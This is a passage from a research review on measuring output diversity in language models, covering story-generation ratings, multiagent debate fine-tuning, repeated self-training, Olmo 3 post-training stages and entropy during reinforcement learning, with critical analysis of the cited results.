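That problem appears in Solati Dehkordi and Lampos's (2026) comparison of whole systems, *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*. They used their own method, DivLM, to train Llama-3.1-8B to write more varied stories, and compared DivLM with two earlier methods, DDPO and DQO. Three people rated five stories for each of 30 prompts. The cosine distances come from ten stories for each of 100 prompts and are scaled to half the embedding dissimilarity defined here.

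| Method | Diversity, rated 1–5 | Quality, rated 1–5 | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivLM | 3.87 | 4.02 | 0.226 |
| DDPO | 2.95 | 1.79 | 0.236 |
| DQO | 2.82 | 4.01 | 0.135 |

DDPO has the highest cosine distance, by a small margin over DivLM, but the raters placed it far below DivLM and barely above DQO. Its stories were poor, and an automatic check found that fewer than 2% of them were complete. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that people hesitate to call a set diverse when the stories in it are bad. DDPO's cosine distance may also be high because its stories were broken in many different ways. The ratings cannot settle which of these happened, and three systems are too few to estimate how often cosine distance and raters disagree like this.

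Using a language model as the judge adds a further source of error. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, had five models rate the same outputs. The models' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.65 for the responses' novelty and 0.59 for quality, but only 0.39 for the diversity of a set. All five gave the same diversity score to just 5% of the 95 sets. Gemini 3 Flash, the study's main judge, rated diversity 0.6 to 1.2 points higher than the other four did on a five-point scale. The ratings of one such judge are therefore an uncertain standard for testing a measure.

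### Agreement between measures

Chen and colleagues also compared a judge, an embedding measure and a word-sequence measure on 5,809 sets of ten responses. The sets came from 60 conditions, each a combination of a model, a dataset and a way of generating responses. The datasets covered open-ended questions, creative writing and mathematics. The table gives rank correlations for diversity.

| Pair of measures | Averages of the 60 conditions | Individual response sets |
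|---|---|---|
| Judge and embeddings | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Judge and word sequences | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Embeddings and word sequences | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The middle column is the relevant one for graphs of diversity over training, because they plot averages across many prompts. Correlations of 0.55 to 0.67 mean that the measures usually move in the same direction, but there are many exceptions, such as the opposite trends on the Olmo 3 story prompts.

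Differences in text quality may also explain some of the agreement. If incoherent text raises every score, the measures will correlate across conditions even if they disagree about coherent text. But when Zhang and colleagues compared measures pair by pair, most agreed fairly well on good sentences, while on damaged ones the embedding measures agreed closely with one another and poorly with self-BLEU. So the effect of bad text on agreement depends on which measures are compared and on the kind of damage.

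### Entropy rate and embedding dissimilarity

None of these comparisons includes the sampler's own entropy, the part of NLL that reflects variety. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) related this entropy directly to embedding dissimilarity. The study used base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing. Each model answered 100 prompts per task, 100 times each.

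For each prompt and model, they computed the average entropy per token and the embedding dissimilarity of the 100 answers, then fitted a regression. Leaving out the adjustments for answer length, task, prompt and model family, it is

log [D / (1 − D)] = α + 0.688 R − 0.325 F + 1.323 (R × F)

D is the expected dissimilarity and R is the entropy per token, in standard deviations from its mean. F is 1 for a fine-tuned model and 0 for a base model. The slope on R is 0.688 for base models and 0.688 + 1.323 = 2.011 for fine-tuned ones. If a model's answers have a dissimilarity of 0.10, one more standard deviation of entropy raises it to 0.18 for a base model and 0.45 for a fine-tuned one.

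Answers with more entropy per token lie further apart, even after adjusting for length, which is the most direct evidence that the two families of measure are related. Cheng and colleagues also conclude from the steeper slope for fine-tuned models that these models turn uncertainty into differences of meaning more efficiently. The slope may instead be steeper because fine-tuned models have much lower entropy, so a step of one standard deviation may be larger than the range they normally cover. On mathematics, they had an effective 1.15 to 1.51 choices per token, compared with 1.23 to 5.31 for base models. If dissimilarity rises quickly at low entropy and then levels off, a straight line fitted to the fine-tuned models will be steeper even if both kinds of model follow the same curve. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings hold with other encoders, diversity measures and forms of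 regression, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

The result applies only partly to held-out NLL, because R leaves out the sampler's divergence from the scorer. The slope also differs so much between base and fine-tuned models that no fixed rate converts a change in entropy into a change in dissimilarity.

### Long mathematical solutions

The tests with the clearest labels use very short texts. The McDiv story endings average about 50 bytes, and the EmbDivBench items are single sentences. A mathematical solution can be a hundred times longer. Solutions to the same problem also share its numbers and most of its vocabulary, so a change of method may alter only a small part of the text.

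The mathematics experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how hard embedding dissimilarity is to interpret. They used the 100 easiest problems from Creative Math, a dataset that tests whether models can find creative but valid solutions, and varied the system prompt, the general instructions that a model receives before the problem. When 20 solutions came from ten system prompts instead of one, embedding dissimilarity rose from 0.071 to 0.101. The score alone does not show whether this increase reflects new methods or new styles of explanation, since system prompts easily change a model's tone.

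Mistakes can raise the scores too. With ordinary sampling on Creative Math, the judge's ratings for three models were:

| Model | Quality (1–5) | Diversity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.76 | 1.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.72 | 2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.63 | 3.24 |

The judge found the solutions more diverse the worse they were. Three models are too few to establish a general relation, but this pattern would be expected if there are more ways to get a problem wrong than right. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suspect that human raters do the opposite and give poor stories lower diversity scores. Embedding dissimilarity can fail to detect mistakes at all, as it did in the GSM8K experiment by Karouzos and colleagues.

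None of these tests labels the method each solution uses, so they don't show whether any of the measures can count methods. A suitable test could follow McDiv, using problems with several known methods and having mathematicians label the method in each solution. Some sets of solutions would contain one method in several wordings, like solutions A and B to 15 × 12, and others would contain different methods, like A and C. A third kind would repeat one method with different mistakes, like A and D. To avoid the flaw in McDiv, the designers should randomly choose which solution to paraphrase and check that the two kinds of correct set have similar lengths and similar average NLL.

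Ordinary held-out NLL would then do no better than chance at distinguishing sets of solutions that use one method from sets that use several, because the check makes its average the same for both. Embedding dissimilarity and conditional surprise could do better because they compare solutions with one another. Their success would depend on whether the encoder or scorer gives a larger difference for a change of method than for a change of wording. For the solutions to 15 × 12, it would have to place A closer to B than to C.

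## The multiagent fine-tuning experiment

Subramaniam and colleagues tracked NLL, embedding dissimilarity and accuracy together over five rounds of fine-tuning on mathematics problems. They studied self-improvement, in which a model trains on its own answers without outside labels. Such training usually stops helping after two or three rounds, which they attribute to falling diversity. To counter this, they train several copies of a model separately, each on its own answers, so that the copies become less alike.

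### The procedure

The system has three generation agents, which write the initial answers, and three critic agents, which revise them. All six start as copies of one model. A training round has six steps:

1. Each generation agent answers every training question.
2. A model summarises the other agents' answers for each critic.
3. Each critic writes a new answer, using the summary and the earlier answer from the generation agent with the same number.
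4. The most common final answer among the critics becomes the label for the question. The true answer plays no part.
5. Each generation agent trains on those of its own initial answers that match the label.
6. Each critic trains on its own exchanges that ended at the label. Some of these began with a different answer, which the critic corrected, and others matched the label throughout. A setting fixes the mix of the two.

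Researchers call steps 1 to 3 multiagent debate, although the agents only revise their answers and do not argue for opposing sides.

Suppose the three generation agents answer "What is 15 × 12?" with solutions A, C and D, and the critics then answer 180, 180 and 170. The label is the majority answer, 180. Agent 1 trains on A, which splits 12 into 10 and 2, and agent 2 trains on C, which uses doubling and halving. Agent 3 gets no training example from this question because D ends in 170. Over hundreds of questions, each agent trains only on its own solutions that reach the majority answer.

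The baseline is a single model that trains on the debate answers that match the label and then plays every role in the debate. Subramaniam and colleagues note that the answers at the end of a debate often share a style and method, so repeated training on them makes the model's answers less varied.

The main test used MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Subramaniam and colleagues drew 500 training problems and 500 test problems at random from levels 1 to 3. For systems with a debate, they measured the accuracy of the majority vote after the critics had answered.

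### Accuracy after one round and after five

The table gives the percentage of the 500 test problems answered correctly, either before training or after one round of training. Phi-3, Mistral and LLaMA-3 are open models with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 is an older OpenAI model.

| System | Phi-3 | Mistral | LLaMA-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one answer | 45.6 | 16.6 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
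| Untrained, with debate | 53.4 | 18.2 | 51.6 | 55.7 |
| Single tuned model, with debate | 56.8 | 19.2 | 52.4 | 56.8 |
| Separately tuned generation agents, no critics | 56.6 | 19.0 | 50.5 | 50.8 |
| Full multiagent fine-tuning | 58.8 | 22.5 | 57.4 | 60.6 |

Much of the improvement comes from debate, without any training. For Phi-3, debate adds 7.8 points, tuning a single model adds another 3.4, and replacing the single model with separately tuned agents adds the last 2.0. The full method scores higher than the single tuned model in all four comparisons, but each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and none of the gaps reaches two standard errors. Every system answered the same problems, so comparing them problem by problem could be more precise.

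The fourth row counts against an explanation based on diversity. Separately tuned generation agents without critics did no better than the single tuned model for any of the four language models, and for GPT-3.5 they scored 6 points lower. If differences between the generation agents were enough to raise accuracy, they should have beaten the single tuned model. The advantage after one round depended on the critics, which were trained specifically to correct wrong answers.

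With multiagent fine-tuning, Phi-3's accuracy rose from 58.8% after round one to 66.0% after round five, and Mistral's rose from 22.5% to 28.2%. The single model peaked after round one and then declined, so by round five it was roughly 9 points or more behind for both Phi-3 and Mistral. A 9-point gap is about three standard errors, so the five-round result is considerably stronger than the one-round result. However, these standard errors account only for the limited number of test problems, not for how much the results would vary if the training were repeated from the start.

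Mistral's improvement is surprising because many of its training labels were probably wrong. Before training, its debates reached the right answer on only 18.2% of the test problems. If they did about as well on the training problems, roughly four in five of the first-round labels were wrong. Training may have taught the model to set out its work better or finish its answers more reliably even when the labels were wrong, but Subramaniam and colleagues did not test this.

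The method also worked in other settings after a single round. LLaMA-3 scored 34.2% on problems from all five levels of MATH, compared with 29.8% for untrained debate. Phi-3 reached 60.4% on the easier levels with five agents of each kind. Mistral agents trained on MATH solved 54 of 100 GSM8K problems. Untrained debate, the best of the other methods, solved 51, but a difference of three problems could easily be chance.

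### How the diversity measures moved

Subramaniam and colleagues tracked diversity with four measures. Two of them, embedding dissimilarity and negative log-likelihood (NLL), compare the text of the solutions. NLL here is based on the probabilities that one critic assigns to the other critics' answers. Its values lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so it must be an average per token, because the total for a whole solution would be far higher.

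The answer-agreement measure uses only the final answers. For each problem,

disagreement = 1 − (number of agents whose final answer matches the majority / number of agents)

and the score is the average over the 500 test problems. With three agents, a problem scores 0 if all of them agree, 1/3 if two agree and 2/3 if all three differ. This measure needs neither an encoder nor a scoring model, so it is the easiest of the four to interpret.

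The fourth measure is an estimate of KL divergence between agents, based on likelihoods from Gemma-2 2B.

| Measure | Models | Separately tuned agents | Single tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL under another critic | LLaMA-3, Mistral | rose | fell |
| Embedding dissimilarity | Phi-3, Mistral, LLaMA-3 | roughly level | fell |
| Disagreement on final answers | Phi-3, Mistral | roughly level | fell |
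| Estimated KL divergence | Phi-3, Mistral | roughly level | lower throughout |

All four measures agree in direction, but some are stronger evidence than others. NLL is the only one that clearly rose for the separately tuned agents, but when the critic is retrained, specialisation alone can raise it without any agent's own answers becoming more varied. Subramaniam and colleagues partly accept this, since they interpret a rise in NLL alongside rising accuracy as a sign of specialisation.

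Disagreement is better evidence, partly because the comparison put the separately tuned agents at a disadvantage. They gave their final answers after a debate, which usually makes answers more similar, while the single model answered the same question three times without seeing its other answers. Even so, only the separately tuned agents kept their level of disagreement.

Subramaniam and colleagues also estimated how far the LLaMA-3 agents had moved from the original model. The estimated distance rose over the rounds for both generation agents and critics, and was generally higher for critics. However, distance from the original model does not by itself measure diversity.

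### Do diversity and accuracy rise together?

For Phi-3 and Mistral, Subramaniam and colleagues plotted embedding dissimilarity against accuracy, with one point per round. They report a positive correlation and conclude that more diverse responses can generally help a model keep improving over many rounds.

Each model contributes only five points per training method, all from successive rounds of one training run. Any two quantities that change steadily over five rounds will be strongly correlated, even if neither affects the other. Checking whether accuracy rose most in the rounds when dissimilarity rose most would be more informative, but five rounds give only four such changes per model.

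The correlation is also in tension with the trends in the table. Embedding dissimilarity stayed roughly level for the separately tuned agents while Phi-3 gained 7 points of accuracy, so changes in dissimilarity can't account for much of that gain. Diversity and improvement are most clearly associated when the two training methods are compared, since the method that kept its diversity also kept improving and the other did neither. That fits a weaker claim, that a system needs to keep some diversity to go on learning from its own answers.

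Even the weaker claim needs a comparison in which only diversity differs. The two methods differ in several other ways:

- One trains six models and the other trains one.
- One has critics with special training in correcting mistakes.
- The single model may get up to three times as many examples per round as each generation agent, because it trains on matching answers from all three agents. It could therefore overfit sooner.

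A better experiment would train the six agents as before, then use copies of one generation agent in all three generation roles and copies of one critic in all three critic roles. This would keep the specialised roles and remove only the differences between agents with the same role.

The choice of which answers to compare can also distort the measure. Embedding dissimilarity covers only final responses that match the majority answer, so a problem counts only if at least two agents agree on it. As agents improve, they start to agree on harder problems, which adds those problems to the average. Suppose that solutions to easy problems have a dissimilarity of 0.2 and solutions to hard ones 0.4. If 60 easy problems and 10 hard ones count in round one, the average is 0.23. If 60 easy problems and 30 hard ones count in round five, it is 0.27. Dissimilarity has risen because accuracy rose, even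 though the solutions to each problem are no more varied than before. Reporting the measure on a fixed set of problems, on which the agents agreed in every round, would remove this effect. It would still be unclear which T5 vector the researchers used in place of the missing classification token.

### Raising the temperature

Raising the sampling temperature is an easy way to make answers more varied. Subramaniam and colleagues ran the single-model method at temperatures of 1 and 2, and multiagent fine-tuning beat it at both throughout. They conclude that raising the temperature does not produce the kind of diversity that improves accuracy, probably because high temperatures also make individual answers less accurate.

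Sampling at a temperature of 2 can sharply reduce accuracy in mathematics. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and at each step the model chooses between a right token, with probability 0.99, and a wrong one. It gets the whole solution right about 90% of the time. At a temperature of 2, the probability of the right token falls to 0.91 per step, and the success rate falls to about 38%. The experiment therefore changed accuracy directly as well as diversity. It shows that randomness is a poor substitute for separate training, but it cannot show that the differences between separately trained agents caused the gain in accuracy. A temperature of 1.2 or 1.5 would have been a fairer comparison.

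The researchers also tried giving each untrained agent a label in its prompt, such as "GEN1", with a short description of its role. This did not improve LLaMA-3's accuracy on MATH, which was 50.8% with the labels and 51.6% with plain debate, compared with 57.4% after multiagent fine-tuning. They did not report whether the labels made the answers more diverse.

### Why disagreement must eventually fall

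Disagreement on final answers cannot go on rising with accuracy, because agents that all give the right answer also agree with one another. For any problem, at least as many agents give the most common answer as give the right one. Averaging over problems gives

disagreement ≤ 1 − average accuracy of the individual agents

With three agents, disagreement also cannot exceed 2/3. The table compares this limit with the disagreement expected if the agents succeed or fail independently and never make the same mistake.

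| Accuracy of each agent | Highest possible disagreement | Disagreement in the simple case |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 66% | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The limit depends on the accuracy of individual agents, which can be lower than their vote's accuracy. If two of three agents are right on every problem and the third is always wrong, the vote is 100% accurate and disagreement is 1/3. But as each agent's accuracy approaches 100%, disagreement has to approach zero.

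Agents with accuracies of 28% and 66% can still disagree often, so the MATH results do not conflict with the limit. Agents can disagree much less on simple arithmetic, where the Phi-3 system that Subramaniam and colleagues trained reached 99.4% after one round. Any positive relation between accuracy and disagreement on MATH would have to reverse as the agents approached perfect scores.

The simple case also suggests that the steady disagreement on MATH is a good sign for multiagent fine-tuning. Higher accuracy should reduce disagreement if the agents' errors stay as similar as before. So if individual accuracy rose along with the vote's, disagreement could hold steady only because the agents' mistakes coincided less often, which is a sign of specialisation.

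NLL and embedding dissimilarity have no such limit. Solutions A and C to 15 × 12 are both correct, so a system that never makes mistakes could still produce both.

### The specialisation model

To explain how identical copies could grow apart, Subramaniam and colleagues offer a small mathematical model. Problems belong to three topics, A, B and C, and each agent has a skill in each topic, equal to the share of its problems that the agent answers correctly. In every round the agent trains on the problems it got right, so it practises most where it is already strongest. The rule for topic A is

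new S_A = S_A × [1 + S_A / (S_A + S_B + S_C)]

with the same rule for B and C. The three skills are then divided by their total so that they sum to one, which represents an agent's limited capacity.

Agents start with equal skills, and chance gives one topic a small lead. Take an agent with skills of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. Their sum is 1, so the rule gives

- topic A: 0.34 × 1.34 = 0.4556
- topics B and C: 0.33 × 1.33 = 0.4389 each

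These total 1.3334, and dividing each by it gives new skills of 0.3417, 0.3292 and 0.3292. Topic A's lead has grown by about a quarter, from 0.0100 to 0.0125. Repeating the step eventually takes the skill in A to 1 and the other two to 0. If other agents happen to start with a lead in B or C, the group ends up with specialists in different topics.

However, the skills change slowly at first, and after five steps, the number of training rounds in the experiment, they are still close together at 0.354, 0.323 and 0.323. Nothing in the model pushes agents towards different topics either. If each of three agents picks its topic independently and at random, the chance that they cover all three topics is 6 in 27, or 22%.

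More importantly, the model cannot explain an improvement in accuracy. The division makes an agent's three skills sum to one, so their average is always one third afterwards. In the worked step, the average was 0.444 before the division. A fully specialised agent solves every problem in one topic and none in the others, so if the topics are equally common, its accuracy is the same as when it began.

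Specialisation can even make a majority vote less accurate in this model. Suppose that wrong answers never coincide and that the system breaks ties at random. With three independent agents that each have a skill of one third in every topic, the vote is right on about 41% of problems. Three perfect specialists in different topics always produce one right answer and two different wrong ones, so the vote is right on only a third of problems. But the chance that at least one agent is right rises from 70% to 100%. Specialisation therefore helps in this model only if something can recognise the right answer, which is the critics' role in the full system. This fits the result that separately tuned generation agents did not beat the single tuned model on MATH without critics.

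### Later work on training through debate

No published study appears to have repeated the five-round comparison, but several have tested parts of it. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues also used majority answers from debates as labels in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025). They trained four small models on three sets of mathematics problems, with three copies of a model in each debate. One of their baselines, which they credit to Subramaniam and colleagues, trains a model to imitate the answers that agreed with the majority. This raised debate accuracy in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset and lowered it in 5, and the change was less than 3 points in 9 of the 12. The copies in each debate stay identical in this baseline, so it resembles the single tuned model more than the separately tuned agents. The result supports the view that imitating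 majority answers with one model achieves little, but it does not test whether tuning the agents separately helps.

Other training methods did much better with the same labels. When Samanta and colleagues used preference training to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model favor majority answers over minority ones, its debate accuracy on MATH rose from 32.8% to 59.7%. A single model can therefore gain a lot from debates without becoming several specialists.

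Accuracy in their experiments rose as disagreement fell. For a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, the share of problems on which all three agents agreed rose from 13.4% to 43.4%, while debate accuracy rose from 49.6% to between 54% and 63%, depending on the training method. Across their tests, the correlation between gains in agreement and gains in accuracy was above 0.86. Some of the extra agreement came from answers that were now complete, since the share without a readable final answer fell from 13.8% to 0.6% under a limit of 256 tokens. Samanta and colleagues report that the accuracy gains persist without the limit. Higher accuracy here went with less diverse final answers, whereas Subramaniam and colleagues propose that it goes with more diverse solutions as a whole. Both could be true if varied methods led to the same right answer, but Samanta and colleagues did not measure the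 variety of methods.

Agreement can also rise while accuracy collapses. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this happens when a model is rewarded for matching its own majority answer. If the majority is wrong, training makes the wrong answer more common, which strengthens the majority in the next round. Wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. In an extreme case from *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition that were far too hard for it, so nearly all its majority answers were wrong from the start. The share of its answers that matched the majority approached 100%, and its accuracy fell to zero. The single model's decline in the five-round experiment may be a mild form of the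 same process. If so, its loss of diversity would be as much a result of learning from wrong labels as a cause of lower accuracy.

Two other studies changed the diversity of a debate more directly. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compares ordinary debate among five copies of a model with a version that draws ten candidate answers and starts from a more varied selection of them. The varied version scored higher in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 10.9 points. Part of the advantage may come from drawing ten candidates, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer. *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (2025) reports that teams of models from different families beat teams of identical models when the members were about equally accurate alone. When a team combined a strong model with a weaker one, the result moved towards the stronger model's answer and the weaker model made little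 difference. Both results concern variety during debate, and neither shows that training agents separately is a good way to create it.

The closest test of separate training is *MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026). It used the original study's structure of three generation agents and three critics, but trained each agent on its own 7,500 mathematics problems, with reinforcement learning and true answers instead of majority labels. Pulici, Chu and colleagues then ran an experiment missing from the original study, in which they replaced the three generation agents with copies of one of them, and the three critics with copies of one critic. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, the different agents scored 41.9% and the copies 41.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 1.5 points, which includes zero. By contrast, removing the second round of debate,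 in which the critics revise the answers, lowered the score by 5.2 points.

Pulici and colleagues describe diversity between agents as plausibly helpful but unconfirmed. They tested one model with 1.5 billion parameters after a single cycle of training, which may have been too little for the agents' answers to diverge, and they did not measure how different the answers had become. In the five-round experiment, the gap between the two methods was also small after one round and grew mostly in later rounds.

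## How diversity and accuracy move over ordinary training

Accuracy usually rises and diversity falls, both when a model trains repeatedly on its own answers and when developers turn a base model into an assistant. Under multiagent fine-tuning, however, diversity held steady or rose while accuracy improved. Experiments that change diversity directly give mixed evidence on whether losing diversity limits accuracy.

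### Repeated self-training

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) trained three open models over five rounds. The first round used the solutions supplied with a dataset. In each later round, each model generated its own solutions to the training problems, and the researchers checked the final answers against the correct ones. They compared fine-tuning on correct solutions, preference training on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, and alternating between the two.

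After the first round, Mistral 7B solved 61.8% of GSM8K problems with a single answer. In its best later round, it reached 68.9% with fine-tuning, 71.0% with preference training and 72.8% when the two alternated. Across models and tasks, accuracy tended to level off or fall slightly after four or five rounds.

To measure diversity, Wu and colleagues sampled 50 solutions to each test problem from every version of Mistral, at a temperature of 0.75. They separated right solutions from wrong ones and scored each group with distinct-n, embedding dissimilarity and a measure designed for mathematics:

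distinct equations = number of different equations / total number of equations

Solving 15 × 12 as 30 × 6 adds a new equation, but rewording the prose around an old one does not. All three measures fell over the rounds under every training method, for both right and wrong solutions. Preference training kept slightly more embedding dissimilarity than fine-tuning. Accuracy rose while abilities elsewhere shrank, which Wu and colleagues call "self-improvement reversal".

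To find out where the extra accuracy came from, they also took the problems that a later version solved and the first-round version missed, and sampled up to 64 solutions to each from the first-round version. It solved nearly all of these problems at least once. They conclude that later rounds mostly make a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. This is weak evidence for their multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among five options would almost certainly find the right one in 64 tries. The evidence is stronger for GSM8K, where the answers are numbers.

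Wu and colleagues suggest that lost diversity may also explain why training on GSM8K transferred badly to the harder algebra problems in MATH, where Mistral's accuracy fell over the rounds of fine-tuning or alternation. But two of their results count against this explanation. Preference training also reduced diversity, but it raised overall accuracy on the algebra problems, mainly through gains on the easier ones. When they repeated the alternating method with Llama 2 70B, diversity fell while transfer to MATH improved.

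### Selecting varied solutions to train on

A more direct test is to keep the solutions varied and see whether accuracy benefits. Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, did this with Mistral 7B over six rounds of preference training. Each round of their method works as follows:

1. Sample up to 50 solutions to every training question and add them to those saved from earlier rounds.
2. Separate right solutions from wrong ones, using the true answers.
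3. Discard solutions whose embeddings are extreme outliers.
4. Choose one solution at random, then repeatedly add the one that makes the chosen set most diverse, stopping at five.
5. Pair right solutions with wrong ones and train on the pairs.

The plain version samples new solutions in each training round, without the outlier filter or the diversity-based selection. The table below compares the two versions at 50 samples per question, with accuracy in percent.

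| Measure | GSM8K, plain | GSM8K, DIVE | MATH, plain | MATH, DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding dissimilarity, right solutions | 0.106 | 0.152 | 0.228 | 0.273 |
| Embedding dissimilarity, wrong solutions | 0.168 | 0.224 | 0.283 | 0.326 |
| Accuracy with one answer | 71.8 | 72.2 | 18.6 | 19.4 |
| At least one of 50 answers right | 97.5 | 97.2 | 60.6 | 58.6 |

Diversity among correct solutions was 43% higher on GSM8K and 20% higher on MATH, while accuracy hardly changed. The GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so an accuracy near 72% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, three times the accuracy gain on that test. The MATH test set has 5,000 problems, but every MATH accuracy that Qin and colleagues report is a multiple of 0.2 points, which suggests that they used only 500. If so, the gain of 0.8 points and the drop of 2.0 points could both be due to chance.

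The selection step used distinct-n and Sentence-BERT embeddings, so higher scores on those measures are partly a result of the design. But scores were also higher with two newer encoders and on a count of different equation sequences in the GSM8K solutions, so the greater variety was not just an artefact of the measures used for selection.

In the plain version, diversity fell in every round. The diversity of correct solutions dropped by 43.8% on problems the model usually solved, compared with 19.7% on those it rarely solved. Qin and colleagues also report that selecting for diversity alone, without removing outliers, could reduce accuracy. They suspect that the most unusual solutions were often bad.

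DIVE, which preserved diversity, gained about as much accuracy as the plain version over these six rounds. This suggests that falling diversity was not what limited accuracy, and it shows that a model can become more accurate without its solutions becoming more alike.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Self-training repeats one kind of step. The path from base model to assistant combines several, and Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity after each of them. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, sampling 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. The versions belong to three lineages that share a base model:

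- Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by two other reasoning models.
- Instruct answers directly. Its fine-tuning data came from a wider range of sources.
- RL-Zero skips fine-tuning and preference training and applies reinforcement learning to the base model. It has six versions with different rewards or lengths of training.

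The table shows how much embedding dissimilarity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Instruct's 38% loss is measured against the base model, but its fine-tuning started from Think after Think's own fine-tuning, when only 38% of the base model's diversity was left. Instruct's fine-tuning raised that share to 62%, a gain of 24 percentage points. On one-sentence news summaries, for example, dissimilarity rose from 0.090 to 0.282, compared with 0.451 for the base model. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore increase diversity as well as reduce it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the broader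 data but note that it may also reflect the effect of retraining a model whose answers had already narrowed.

Preference training then removed most of the diversity Instruct had regained. On the same summaries, its dissimilarity fell from 0.282 to 0.083. Think's diversity was already low before that stage. Reinforcement learning slightly raised Think's diversity, mainly on programming and summarization, and slightly lowered Instruct's. Instruct's largest drop was on GSM8K, from 0.141 to 0.078. Both lineages used the same reinforcement learning method, so the difference probably comes from the state of each model when reinforcement learning began. However, each lineage is a single training run, and average changes of 4 or 5 points could easily differ in another run.

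RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity, because these models had not improved much. They solved between 49.8% and 61.0% of GSM8K problems with one answer, while the base model solved 56%, Instruct 80% and Think 93%. When a language model compared their stories with the base model's, theirs won about half the time. A model that behaves much like its base model will keep most of the base model's diversity. Some losses were also much larger than the average. On general instructions, the version trained with a mixture of rewards had a dissimilarity of 0.155, less than half the base model's 0.319.

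Springer and colleagues found more evidence that the fine-tuning data narrow a model's answers. They fine-tuned models with various settings and measured how well each one predicted held-out examples of the same kind of data. Models that predicted these examples better produced less varied stories, and adding more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. They also compared the official base and assistant versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Larger base models produced more varied stories, but larger assistants generally produced less varied ones. This would make sense if large models imitate a narrow set of examples more closely.

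### More varied words, more similar stories

Post-training raised Olmo 3 Think's word-based diversity score on story prompts but lowered its embedding dissimilarity. This can happen because the word-based measure pools the words of all 16 stories, regardless of which story they came from. If a base model repeats a few phrases within each story, the set contains few different word sequences even when the stories have nothing in common. An assistant can write 16 fluent stories with a rich vocabulary, and so many different word sequences, whose embeddings still lie close together because the characters and situations are similar.

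Karouzos and colleagues interpret their results as showing that the finished models express similar content in varied language. The judge also preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. During Think's reinforcement learning, the two measures moved in the opposite directions, with the word-based measure falling on nearly all tasks and embedding dissimilarity rising on most.

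### Switching off the written reasoning

Think's answers might be alike because the model reasons its way to the same conclusion every time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section into the output, so that the model went straight to its answer. They conclude that diversity did not recover, and that training had therefore built the loss of diversity into the model's weights. Their results support this for most tasks but not for summarization. Without the reasoning, accuracy on HumanEval fell by 32 percentage points, a larger drop than on GSM8K.

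| Task | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| Summaries of news articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 |
| Conversations about values (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 |

Removing the reasoning restored 84% of the lost dissimilarity on Reddit posts and 69% on news articles. But the share of news summaries that the judge preferred to a reference summary fell by 48 percentage points, so part of the extra variety may come from bad summaries. In these tasks, the written reasoning seems to make the summaries both better and more alike. On stories and PRISM, most of the loss remained after the reasoning was removed, which fits the conclusion about the weights.

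### Entropy and reward in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, researchers usually track policy entropy, the average entropy of a model's next-token distributions as it answers training problems. It is the H(p) term of negative log-likelihood, measured per token.

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Without intervention, entropy fell steeply at first and then declined towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain happened in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

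A simple curve fitted the two quantities in each run:

R = −a exp(H) + b

In the formula R = b − a·exp(H), R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the run. Since exp(H) is the effective number of choices per token, accuracy rises by a each time that number falls by one. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, accuracy is 26% when H = 1, 47% when H = 0.5 and 60% when H = 0. Entropy cannot go below zero, so the formula caps accuracy at b − a, which is 60% here.

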